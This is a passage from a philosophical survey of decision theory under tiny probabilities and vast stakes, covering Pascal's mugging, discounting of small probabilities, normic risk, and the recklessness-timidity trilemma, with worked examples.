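and these contributions have a finite total. The combined prior escapes de Blanc's theorem because it has no computable floor. A short program can describe so many people that dividing by their number pushes the probability below any limit one could calculate from the program.

Yudkowsky objects that such an agent could not learn that the stakes really are enormous. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, and the agent puts the chance at one in a googolplex. Even if the mugger then opens a gap in the sky, the agent still refuses, because it would need more than a googol bits of evidence and human eyes deliver about a million bits a second. The agent would also reject simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy if they implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people.

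The penalty doesn't cause this problem when the stakes are the size of the visible universe. Yudkowsky estimates that if Earth's inhabitants control the fate of $10^{80}$ future centuries of life, the prior probability of being one of those inhabitants is about $10^{-68}$. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which a person can get by looking around the room.

For larger stakes, Yudkowsky considers the reply that the agent can act sensibly without being convinced. If the fire in the sky is a billion times likelier when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the chance that the mugger is honest from $1/N$ to $10^9/N$. A $10^9/N$ chance of saving $N$ lives is worth a billion lives in expectation, so the agent pays. Its decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number of lives promised. Yudkowsky finds this suspiciously clever, since the agent hands over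 the money while still almost certain that the mugger is lying.

Yudkowsky's preferred reply was that a reasoner with limited computing power may have got the prior wrong. If it sees the sky open, it should update on that evidence and also reconsider how it came to assign the mugger's claim such a tiny probability. Imagining the sky opening is no reason to do this, so the mugger cannot get the money by describing it. The advice is sensible but not yet precise enough to program, and Yudkowsky called the problem "wide-open".

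De Blanc's theorem suggests that the difficulty extends beyond Hanson's particular penalty. If utility is computable and unbounded in the way the theorem assumes, any prior that makes the sums converge must rule out some computable hypotheses or make some of them improbable beyond any computable limit. The evidence needed to establish those hypotheses then has no computable limit either.

### Gambles that turn against fanaticism

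Tarsney argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that fanaticism leads to similar gambles even without adding up utilities. Suppose a fanatic would give up one certain year of happy life for a one-in-four chance of five years, five certain years for a one-in-eight chance of 41, and 41 certain years for a one-in-sixteen chance of 657. Fanaticism guarantees that some prize is always big enough for the next trade. Now suppose a green coin determines which of these prizes the fanatic gets, with one year if the first flip ends the game, five if the second does, then 41, 657 and so on.

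The fanatic prefers this green ticket to five certain years, because it includes a one-in-eight chance of 41 years and all its other prizes are better than nothing. By the same reasoning, the ticket is better than 41 certain years, or 657, or any other prize it could give. This step uses only transitivity and stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance.

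Tarsney turns this into a money pump. A separate blue coin determines the prizes of two other tickets. The first pays 5, 41, 657 and so on, and the second pays 41, 657 and so on, so the second always pays more. But if the fanatic chooses the second ticket, they may swap its prize for the green ticket after seeing how the blue coin landed and before anyone flips the green coin. The fanatic knows in advance that the green ticket will look better whatever the prize is. Choosing the second blue ticket therefore amounts to choosing the green one, which is worse than the first blue ticket. So the fanatic takes the first blue ticket and is certain to get less than the second would have paid.

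A fanatic could avoid the loss by resolving to take the second ticket and keep the prize. Tarsney doubts that an earlier plan should override a later preference that is just as rational. Tarsney thinks the fanatic does better to accept that rational agents sometimes end up with less than they could have had when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, though that is still a considerable drawback.

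Russell and Isaacs argue in *Infinite Prospects* (2020) that infinite utilities would not help. To someone who values money without limit, a St. Petersburg ticket is worth more than any finite sum. But it is certain to pay a finite sum, so it is worth less than anything better than every finite sum. No value can meet both conditions, so the ticket has no fair price in any number system. They trace the problem to an infinite version of the Independence axiom, which covers mixtures of infinitely many prospects. A St. Petersburg ticket is a mixture of its prizes and also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself. Since the ticket is better than each prize, the axiom implies that it is better than itself.

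A fanatic can accept Independence for finite mixtures and reject the infinite version. Russell and Isaacs reply that the usual arguments for the finite axiom also support the infinite one. One such argument is that an agent should not pay to avoid free information. They give the example of Lin, who would pay to avoid it. If Lin already has one St. Petersburg ticket, she will swap it for another ticket and $100. But if she first learns what the other ticket pays, she will refuse, however much that is.

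Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that the difficulty also remains if we give up totals and rely on simple comparisons. Let lottery $W$ create 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives with the St. Petersburg probabilities, and let $X$ and $Y$ each create 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities. $W$ is better than $X$ and better than $Y$. If events in a distant galaxy make no difference to which local option is better, then $W$ here and a copy of $W$ there must be better than $X$ here and $Y$ there. But an extra coin flip can link the lotteries. On heads, $X$ creates one life and $Y$ creates twice as many as $W$, minus one. On tails, $X$ and $Y$ swap roles. Each still has the right probabilities, but together they always create as many lives as two copies of $W$, so the two pairs are equally good after all. Some arguments for fanaticism depend on the principle about distant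 galaxies, and Russell concludes that the general form of this principle is inconsistent with fanaticism.

All these arguments need a gamble with infinitely many outcomes. A fanatical agent that meets de Blanc's assumptions cannot reply that nobody ever faces such a gamble. If its utility is bounded below but not above, every policy it considers has infinite expected utility.

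## Ignoring small probabilities, and what finer descriptions do to the rule

An agent whose expected utilities are infinite could make them finite by ignoring the least likely outcomes. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this for his own game in a 1714 letter. Kosonen quotes his advice that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they add a great deal to the expectation. To follow this advice, an agent needs to know how small a probability must be before it can be neglected.

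### Where to put the threshold

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon took his threshold for ignoring small probabilities from mortality tables. In *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, translated by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), he put the odds at 10,189 to 1 that a 56-year-old man will live through the next 24 hours. He argued that a healthy man of that age doesn't fear dying before tomorrow. Since he thought no fear is stronger than the fear of death, he concluded that any chance below 1 in 10,000 should count as zero, whatever we hope for or fear. By this rule, someone who buys one ticket in a lottery with a single prize and 10,000 blanks has no reason to hope. Buffon added that if the person bought a ticket every day, one could bet at even odds that he would die before winning.

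Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, replied in 1762 that the people who die on a given day include those who were already ill, so a healthy man who doesn't worry about dying that day is ignoring a smaller risk. Bernoulli suggested 1 in 100,000. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, sets the threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he is willing to ignore the chance of a fair coin landing tails at least fifty times in a row.

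Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times as high as Monton's, so the two can lead to different choices. All of these thresholds exclude Bostrom's mugger, whose chance of delivering is one in 10 quadrillion. But in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), Martin Smith describes a stranger who threatens to start a nuclear war unless he gets a wallet, and supposes there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he can and will do it. Buffon would ignore the threat and keep the wallet. Under Monton's threshold the threat still counts, and several billion deaths easily outweigh a wallet. Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold. Kosonen finds this reasonable for a person's own preferences, but less reasonable for questions about which prospects are morally better.

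The historian Edward Gibbon had a more basic objection to Buffon. In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796), he agreed that people ignore such chances but said this was the effect of "thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He asked whether we would be perfectly easy if a public lottery were about to pick someone to die at once and our name were on one of the ten thousand tickets. If Gibbon was right, an agent that does reflect can't use our calm about dying before tomorrow as a guide to which chances to ignore.

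In 2014 Nick Smith made the weaker claim that a rational agent may ignore very small probabilities but does not have to, and that the threshold can vary between situations. His example was the Pasadena game, whose expected utility depends on the order in which its terms are added. If the agent ignores every sufficiently long run of flips, only finitely many terms remain and their order no longer matters. The value still depends on the threshold, and is about 0.73 with Buffon's and 0.68 with Monton's.

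### Finer descriptions

The simplest exact version of the rule is what Kosonen calls *naive discounting*. The agent removes every outcome whose probability is below a threshold $t$ and scales up the other probabilities so that they again add up to one. In other words, it calculates expected utility on the supposition that some outcome of non-negligible probability occurs:

$$EU_t(X)=\frac{\sum_{p_X(o)\ge t}\,p_X(o)\,u(o)}{\sum_{p_X(o)\ge t}\,p_X(o)}.$$

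Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000 and someone offers the agent a free ticket in a lottery with a million tickets, where ticket number $n$ pays $n$ dollars. The average prize is about $500,000, but each prize has only a one in a million chance, so the agent removes them all. Both sums in the formula are then zero, which leaves the ticket's value undefined. An agent with less information, which knew only that half the tickets pay more than $500,000, would have two outcomes with a probability of one half each and could still use the rule.

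The failure can also be dangerous. Martin Smith imagines wanting to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 such houses has asbestos in the walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. If we ignore probabilities below 1 in 15,000, the chance of releasing asbestos is still too high to ignore. But the chance of releasing blue asbestos is only 1 in 20,000, and so is the chance of releasing brown, so someone who lists them separately ignores both and drills. In a worse case from Kosonen, someone celebrates by firing a gun into the air over a crowd. The chance that the bullet hits any particular person is negligible, but it will very probably hit somebody. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the de minimis principle*, object that a threshold can in this way lead an agent to ignore even a certain death.

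Requiring the most detailed description available would bring back the problem of the million-ticket lottery. Anyone who recorded the exact quantity and composition of the dust could distinguish millions of results of drilling, each with a probability below the threshold.

Chad Lee-Stronach instead proposed a relative threshold, which removes an outcome only if it is much less probable than the most probable one. Some outcome then always remains, so a very precise agent doesn't ignore everything, as it would with an absolute threshold. But dividing up the ordinary outcomes makes the strange ones relatively more probable, so a very precise agent ends up ignoring nothing. For example, an evening on which Pascal pays the mugger and nothing happens can go in more than 10 quadrillion slightly different ways. If Pascal lists them separately, each may be no more probable than the mugger delivering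 the happy days, and he then has to consider the mugger's promise again.

### Dividing outcomes by their utility

A more principled repair is to count two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. Blue and brown asbestos then count as one outcome, because they are equally harmful, and so do all the versions of an uneventful evening that Pascal likes equally. This does not help with the million-ticket lottery, where every prize is different. Kosonen notes that an agent could lower its threshold in such cases until it no longer ignores every outcome. But lowering the threshold does not work when a dart may land on any point of a board and each point has a different utility and a probability of zero.

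*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) shows that a small difference between two cases is enough to defeat the repair. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of going astray. Neither may take a non-negligible risk of killing civilians, and probabilities below 0.003 count as negligible. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it, so he must not fire. If Doris's goes astray, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people in it or one with 101. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.002, so Doris may ignore both and fire.

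Lowering the threshold does not help a third commander, Morris. Suppose his missile is slightly safer, with a 0.0029 chance of going astray, which is small enough to ignore, so he may fire. Now someone offers him one of 400 different prizes, drawn at random, if the test goes well. Each successful outcome then has a probability of about 0.0025, so it is ignored too. If Morris lowers the threshold to 0.0024 to make the successful outcomes count, the accident also counts, and he must not fire, although he could have if nobody had offered him a free prize.

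The repair therefore works only if the agent is indifferent between many outcomes. The more precisely an agent calculates utilities, the fewer ties it finds. If it looked closely enough at blue and brown asbestos, it would probably assign them different utilities too.

### Kosonen's attempts to state the rule better

Naive discounting has another fault, unrelated to how outcomes are described. It violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that an option at least as good in every state, and better in some possible state, is better. Suppose a free ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1,000,000. If the threshold is higher than one in a million, the agent is indifferent between the ticket and nothing. In Barrington's example, a doctor may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. One vaccine kills one patient in 100 million and another kills one in a million. Both risks are below the threshold,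 so the doctor has no reason to prefer the safer vaccine.

*Lexical discounting* uses the full expected utility to break ties. With finite utilities, the agent now takes the free ticket and the doctor avoids the pink vaccine. But Kosonen finds another violation of dominance. A random number generator returns a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 0.03:

| Prospect | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
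|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is the same as A except that the number 50 pays $100 instead of $10. The chance of $100 is below the threshold in both prospects, so the agent removes it. A then has a 0.50 chance of $10 out of a remaining 0.99, which is worth $5.05. B has a 0.49 chance of $10 out of a remaining 0.98, which is worth $5.00. The agent prefers A, even though B has the better prize, because it ignores the prize for 50 once that prize is raised to $100.

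*State discounting* avoids this by removing improbable states from both prospects at once. Here it removes the numbers 50 and 51, the prospects tie on the rest, and the full expected utility favours B. The agent still has to decide how to divide up the states. If it groups together all the numbers that make no difference to either prospect, it can go round in a circle. The threshold is now 0.02:

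| Prospect | 1 | 2 | 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

- A against B: the numbers 1 and 2 form one state with a probability of 0.02, which just counts. A is worth $20 and B $10, so the agent prefers A.
- B against C: the number 1 is a state of its own with a probability of 0.01, so the agent removes it. B pays $10 on the rest and C pays $1, so the agent prefers B.
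- C against A: the prospects pay the same if the number is 1 and differ if it is 2, so these are now separate states. The agent removes both. C pays $1 on the rest and A pays nothing, so the agent prefers C.

The agent ranks A over B, B over C, and C over A. This violates *acyclicity*, and whichever of the three the agent chooses, it ranks another one higher. (Expected value ranks A first at $20, then C at $10.99, then B at $10.) The cause is again a finer description. Comparing A with C splits a state that was probable enough to count into two states that are each too improbable to count.

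The agent could divide the states once for all the available prospects together. When A, B and C are available, it then removes the numbers 1 and 2 and chooses B. If C is withdrawn, it switches to A, even though it would not have chosen C. Both ways of dividing the states also violate stochastic dominance when separate coins decide the prizes. Suppose A pays $10 with probability 0.50 and $100 with probability 0.01, as in the earlier table, and B pays $10 with probability 0.49 and $100 with probability 0.02, but each prospect has its own coin, which pays $100 if it lands on its edge. The agent removes every state in which either coin lands on its edge, and so prefers A. The agent could instead compare each prospect with the status quo rather than with the other prospects, but this removes different states from A and B and brings back the violation of dominance from the earlier table.

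Kosonen's more successful versions work with *cumulative* probabilities. In *stochastic discounting*, the agent asks how likely it is to get at least a certain amount. If a prospect's positive utilities are $u_1<u_2<\dots$, and $u_m$ is the highest level that it has at least a chance $t$ of reaching or exceeding, its gains are worth

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}P(u\ge u_i)\,(u_i-u_{i-1}),\qquad u_0=0.$$

This is the same as replacing every prize above $u_m$ with $u_m$. Losses work the same way, and the full expected utility again breaks ties. For both A and B, the chance of at least $10 is 0.51 and the chance of $100 is small enough to ignore. Each is therefore worth $5.10, and B wins the tie-break.

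The cumulative version also passes the test that naive discounting failed. In the million-ticket lottery, the chance of winning at least $999,991 is 1 in 100,000. The agent treats the nine higher prizes as $999,991, which lowers the ticket's value by less than a hundredth of a cent. The chance of asbestos of some kind is 1 in 10,000, so the agent counts it. If blue asbestos turns out to be slightly worse than brown, the agent treats it as no worse than brown. Doris must take into account a 0.004 chance of killing at least 99 people. An agent that describes outcomes more finely gets nearly the same answer, because splitting a prize into two similar ones barely changes the chance of getting at least that much.

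Under *tail discounting*, the agent orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, cuts a probability of $t$ off each end, and calculates the expected utility of the rest. This rule also ranks B above A. Both versions satisfy dominance in Kosonen's test cases, but both violate Independence, which leaves their users open to a money pump.

Both versions are still sensitive to precise probabilities. If the threshold is one in a million, a chance of $10^{18}$ happy days counts for nothing when its probability is just below the threshold, but is worth a trillion days when its probability exactly equals it. The thirtieth decimal place of a probability could settle the choice. Kosonen allows that the threshold might be vague, but that makes it harder to locate and leaves open what to do near it.

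### Cibinel's dilemma

A lottery can consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a procedure for telling these outcomes from the mugger's promise. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or to cyclic preferences.

In one of Kosonen's versions, dividing states separately for each comparison led the agent from A to B to C and back to A. Another version, tail discounting, avoids this circle but can still lead Pascal to hand over his wallet. Suppose he gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to going to heaven whether or not he pays, and heaven is at least as good as the mugger's 1,000 quadrillion days. With a threshold of one in a million, discounting the top tail removes only a small part of his chance of heaven. The mugger's reward is then in the middle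 of the distribution, where every outcome counts, so its one-in-10-quadrillion chance adds about 100 days to the expected value of paying.

Stochastic discounting has the same problem if the agent applies it to final outcomes. The agent can instead apply it to gains and losses, by first subtracting what would have happened anyway. It then considers the mugger's reward separately and ignores it. Kosonen points out that this version must sometimes violate stochastic dominance. Cibinel considers letting the threshold vary with the context, but argues that this too leads either to fanatical verdicts or to cycles.

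I would not conclude from this that every version fails under precision. The cumulative versions handle finer descriptions well.

But anyone who uses them must either let the verdict on the mugger depend on what Pascal believes about heaven or give up stochastic dominance.

### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Gibbon's lottery suggests that probability may be the wrong basis for ignoring a risk. Martin Smith compares two ways of getting painkillers for a friend with a headache. You can drive to the pharmacy, with a tiny risk of killing someone on the road, or you can enter an innocent person in a lottery in which one marked ticket means death. Most people would make the drive and refuse the lottery, however many tickets it had. But with enough tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill than the drive. An agent that ignores all risks below a probability threshold ignores both,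 so it must choose the lottery if the painkillers are slightly cheaper that way.

Smith's explanation is that a death on the road would be abnormal. Something would have to account for it, such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness. Nothing special has to happen for the marked ticket to come up, because some ticket must. Smith calls this kind of risk *normic*. Each proposition gets a degree of abnormality, from 0 upwards, according to how much explanation it would need given the agent's evidence. Explaining "X or Y" only takes an explanation of whichever is easier, so

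$$ab(X\text{ or }Y)=\min\{ab(X),\,ab(Y)\}.$$

The agent removes the outcomes that are more abnormal than some threshold, and weighs the others by their probabilities as usual.

The minimum rule resolves the lottery case. Some ticket is certain to be drawn, so "ticket 1 or ticket 2 or …" has degree 0. If all the tickets are equally normal, each must also have degree 0, so the agent can't ignore any of them. The rule also resolves the asbestos case, because dividing an outcome that counts always leaves at least one part that counts.

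Finer descriptions can still change the answer, but only up to a point. "The bus is late" covers both heavy traffic and a meteor strike. An agent that treats this as one outcome has to include the meteor in its average, but it can leave the meteor out if it separates the two. Once the agent has separated the normal ways each outcome can happen from the abnormal ones, further division only splits cases it has already kept or removed. Smith proves that such a point always exists. Extra decimal places in the probabilities do not affect what the agent ignores.

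The rule is less useful against the St. Petersburg game. Fifty tails in a row are as normal as any other sequence of fifty flips, so the minimum rule keeps them in the sum, and the expected utility is still infinite. The rule would let an agent ignore the largest prizes only on the grounds that a bank able to pay them would be abnormal. It does not help a fanatic choose among fair lotteries.

Smith himself worries that abnormality does not add up. Suppose 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, and the roof falls if any one of them fails. If each has an independent 3% chance of failing, the roof has a 46% chance of falling. But if each support's failure would be abnormal, the collapse is just as abnormal under the minimum rule, and someone thinking of moving in might ignore it. A probability threshold has the same problem if the agent lists the supports separately, and Smith left the problem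 open. Replying later to critics who hold that risks add up, Smith (2026) argues in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that a new reading of maximal risk can partly avoid their criticisms.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also objected that, on the normic version, an agent might be indifferent between two acts that differ only in an abnormal state, even if one of them is worse there. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, answers that expected utility can break the tie. This works better than it did for lexical discounting, because the agent removes the same states whichever act it is considering. They also object that nobody should ignore the most extreme risks. Smith disagrees, and gives the example of a shopper choosing between two grocery shops, one of which is on a road that passes some diplomatic buildings. Driving there makes it very slightly more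 likely that the shopper will hit an envoy's car and so cause a nuclear war. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore this and choose by distance and price, even if the full calculation would be easy. On this view, the reason for ignoring the risk isn't to save computation, so a faster computer is no reason to stop. But Smith only permits ignoring it, and an agent that prefers to maximise expected utility may do so.

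Evidence can change the verdict. If someone has no symptoms, the hypothesis that they have Lyme disease would need a good deal of explaining, but it would need less if a tick had bitten them. If the sky opened as in *Pascal's Muggle*, the hypothesis that the mugger is an ordinary swindler would be the one that needed explaining, and the agent would have to take the mugger seriously.

### Mugger and Moonshot

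In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek independently developed a similar idea from two cases. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension in return for pocket change. In Moonshot, a warlord withholding medicine that would save millions of children promises to release it for the same pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but would refuse the man and pay the warlord. Snow in Los Angeles is improbable but fits what we know about weather, whereas interdimensional magic would force us to abandon our understanding of the world.

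Kaczmarek first tries measuring how far a possibility departs from the agent's model of the world, and letting the agent ignore whatever is too far away. This goes wrong when the agent is unsure which model is right. Suppose a device built in a garage would destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true, and the agent gives each theory a 50% chance. The destruction of the world is a distance of 1 from the string theory model and 100 from the rival model, so its average distance is 50.5. That still seems far enough away to ignore, but nobody should switch on a device with a 50% chance of destroying the world.

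The revised rule lets an agent ignore an event only if it occurs solely in models that the agent barely believes and that together receive a tiny share of its credence. The rule gives the right answer about the device, the warlord and the mugger. As Kaczmarek acknowledges, it again depends on probability, though now the probability of models rather than events. It also requires models that allow no exceptions. If a model the agent believes allowed even a minute chance of magic, the mugger's promise would no longer count as outlandish.

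When the threshold applies to models, the number of models the agent distinguishes matters. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and an agent divides its credence equally among 2,000 detailed theories, one of which must be true. Each theory allows some event that the others rule out. Taken one at a time, all 2,000 events fall below the threshold. Kaczmarek could reply that the rule is meant not for serious theories but for ideas that people might give no credence at all if rationality did not forbid it. But if an agent grouped the same theories into ten families, each with a credence of 1 in 10, none of the events would fall below the threshold, and the reply would not be needed.

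## Rounding off small differences

Someone who rounds off small differences treats a 0.990 chance and a 0.989 chance as the same, even though neither chance is small.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, give an exact version of this rule, which they take from the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose two options differ in two respects, such as the size of a prize and the chance of winning it. A person who rounds goes through up to three stages:

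1. If one option is better in both respects, choose it.
2. If the options are similar in exactly one respect, ignore that respect and choose by the other.
3. Otherwise, use some other criterion.

The procedure saves effort because the person can often compare chance with chance and prize with prize, without asking how much of one is worth how much of the other. But it can go round in a circle. Take three job applicants, and suppose that a difference of one point is too small to matter and that intelligence decides when neither score is similar:

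| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

Someone who ignores small differences in intelligence may choose X over Y and Y over Z for their experience, but Z over X for intelligence. Tversky got people to make circular choices like these, and when he told them so, they typically thought they had made a mistake somewhere.

### Two thousand attractive trades

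The devil's offers described earlier exploit the same habit. In a faster version, someone starts with one guaranteed year of happy life, and each trade multiplies the number of years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.99.

| Trades | Chance | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.37 | $10^{100}$ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | $10^{1000}$ |
| 2,000 | 2 in a billion | $10^{2000}$ |

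A person who rounds accepts every trade, because the chances look alike while the number of years clearly differs. After 2,000 trades, they will almost certainly die immediately. If someone then offers the original year back, most people would take it, because the two chances are no longer similar.

More precise arithmetic does not prevent this. If utility is proportional to years of life, each trade multiplies expected utility by 9.9, so an agent that calculates exactly also makes all 2,000 trades. Unlike the agent that rounds, it does not then want to reverse them.

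### The trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how good prospects are must have at least one of three properties:

- **Recklessness** (nearly the same as the positive half of fanaticism): for any sure finite payoff and any probability above zero, that chance of some larger finite payoff is better.
- **Timidity:** however strictly we define "close", there are a finite payoff $x$ and two close probabilities $p>q>0$ such that a chance $p$ of $x$ is no worse than a chance $q$ of $y$, for every finite payoff $y$.
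- **Non-transitivity:** there are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To see why there is no fourth possibility, suppose a theory is not timid. Then, under some definition of "close", a big enough payoff always makes up for a small step down in probability. Starting from a certain payoff, we can keep stepping down, with each prospect better than the last. The steps need not get stuck above some probability, such as 0.3, because every probability within some distance of 0.3 counts as close to it, so one step can reach 0.3 and another can pass it. A finite number of steps can therefore reach any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the certain payoff, so the theory is reckless.

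A reckless agent has the trouble with St. Petersburg gambles described earlier, and it also becomes obsessed with infinite payoffs. It prefers a tiny chance of some large enough finite payoff to a sure thing, and the same chance of an infinite payoff is at least as good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost sure infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a utopia, but if they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything looking for infinite value, even as they grow surer that they will fail.

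Doubting recklessness may not be enough to avoid it. Suppose an agent is unsure which theory of value is right, and ranks prospects by expected utility, as does each theory it takes seriously. Suppose also that it prefers one prospect to another whenever some theory ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. By a theorem of John Harsanyi's, the agent's utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

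$$u=\alpha_1u_1+\alpha_2u_2+\dots+\alpha_nu_n,\qquad \alpha_i>0.$$

If one of these functions has no upper bound, neither does the sum, so a little credence in one reckless theory makes the agent reckless. An agent that considers more theories is more likely to include a reckless one. It could instead follow only the theory it finds most credible, but then it would ignore all the others.

If we give up transitivity, each trade can be an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paradox, Francis finds this unattractive because it is hard to see how a series of improvements could end in something no better. It is also expensive, since a person who pays a little for each trade and then pays to get the original year back ends up with the same year and less money.

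### What it takes to stop

An agent can avoid the circle by tracking the total. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post that defends ignoring small probabilities, proposes that the agent round off each small change but add the changes up, and count the sum once it is large enough to matter. The agent refuses any trade that would lower the probability below its discounting threshold.

With a threshold of one in a million, the agent accepts 1,374 trades and refuses the next. It then has a 1.006-in-a-million chance of $10^{1374}$ years, and the next trade would reduce that chance to 0.996 in a million. The agent would refuse this reduction of about one in a hundred million however many extra years it was offered. It has also given up a certain year of life for a chance of about one in a million, so it will die today almost as surely as the reckless agent. To keep its chance of living above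 one half, it would have to refuse the 69th trade. But with a threshold of one half, it would ignore the result of almost any gamble.

Beckstead and Thomas call this *threshold timidity*. A payoff with a probability below the threshold is never better than another positive payoff with a probability above it, however much larger the first payoff is and however close the two probabilities are. The same rule is harder to accept for harms. To avoid one life of suffering at a probability just above the threshold, the agent would accept $10^{80}$ such lives at a probability just below it.

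The forum post suggests making the discount gradual, so that a probability slightly above the threshold counts for very little. This doesn't remove the jump, because when payoffs are unlimited, a large enough payoff can make up for any positive weight but not for a weight of zero. Suppose the weight of a probability is the amount by which it exceeds one in a million. The 1,374th trade cuts the weight by a factor of 2.6 but multiplies the years by ten, so the agent accepts it. The next trade cuts the weight to zero, so the agent stops at the same trade as before.

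A timid agent's choices can also depend on events it cannot affect. Suppose that, with a probability of 0.9999995 in a million, somebody in a distant galaxy will save one life. We can do one of two things:

- Option A saves one life here in a different case, which has a probability of one in a trillion.
- Option B saves a billion lives here in the same case in which the distant life is saved.

B is about a million times as likely as A to achieve anything, and would save a billion times as many people. But if the agent evaluates the whole world, it chooses A, because A brings the chance that somebody is saved to 1.0000005 in a million, just above the threshold, while B leaves it just below. If nobody in the distant galaxy were going to save anyone, both chances would be negligible, and an agent that broke ties by full expected utility would choose B.

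A timid agent also can't always justify stopping by saying that a small loss of probability matters a lot when the payoff is enormous. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000, except that one win in a hundred partly fails and saves 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it partly fails. Each version almost always saves ten times as many people as the one before, and at worst one person fewer. After a thousand improvements, the raffle saves $10^{1003}$ people with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise. Anyone who thinks no payoff could compensate for the drop from 0.1 to 0.099 has to reject at least one of these improvements, even though it risks only one life.

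### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he is offered $10,000 to turn it up by one setting, but he can never turn it down. Every step looks worth taking, yet by the end he is in such pain that he would give back the whole $10 million to return to 0. Quinn thought most of us are like him, since one more bite or one more cigarette also seems harmless.

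More precise measurement helps here. Voorhoeve and Binmore point out that if every setting felt exactly like the one before, setting 1,000 would feel like setting 0. Some steps must therefore make a difference, even if nobody notices it in a single comparison. Similarly, a meter that shows only whole kilovolts doesn't register most small increases, but its reading changes at some point if the voltage keeps rising. If the man recorded how he felt at each setting many times, he might find that going from 10 to 11 lowers his chance of feeling no discomfort from 0.82 to 0.81. He could then ask whether $10,000 makes up for a difference he had previously rounded to zero.

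He could also compare every setting with 0. Suppose he would need $60,000 at setting 0 to be as well off as at setting 11, but would pay $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than go to setting 749. Setting 11 is then better than setting 749. Because this method gives each setting a number, the resulting ranking cannot be circular. And if the pain of all 1,000 steps outweighs $10 million, the pain of the average step outweighs $10,000, so at least one step is a bad bargain.

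The self-torturer can therefore stop without a strange jump in his preferences. At the best setting, avoiding the next increase in pain is worth a little more than $10,000 to him, and he might well accept the increase for $1 million. The person trading years of life has a harder problem because the payoffs have no limit. Assigning each ticket a number also removes the cycle in that person's preferences, but the agent is then reckless if a big enough payoff can always raise the number, and timid if at some point it cannot.

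### Barrett's defence and the vague threshold

*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives the fullest reply on behalf of agents that stop. It calls any view that rejects fanaticism *moderate*, and argues that the objections to moderation either apply only to some versions of it or also apply to fanaticism. The distant galaxy, for instance, is a problem for an agent that evaluates the whole world. If the agent discounts gains and losses instead of final outcomes, as one version described earlier does, the distant life doesn't affect its decision and it chooses B. This version violates stochastic dominance, which Barrett is inclined to accept. Russell's argument about linked lotteries showed that fanatics who keep stochastic dominance cannot fully ignore distant events either.

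Barrett responds to the long series of trades by denying that a bigger payoff can always make up for a slightly lower probability. It can do so only when both probabilities are non-negligible. The argument for recklessness then works only if no single trade takes the chance from non-negligible to negligible. This seems true in the same way that it seems true that removing one grain of sand can never turn a heap into something that is not a heap. Philosophers call this kind of argument a *sorites*, and everyone agrees that something is wrong with it. Barrett concludes that the threshold is vague. This fits how people judge the cases, since they favour the bigger payoff when both chances are clearly worth considering and reject it when its chance is clearly negligible and the other is not.

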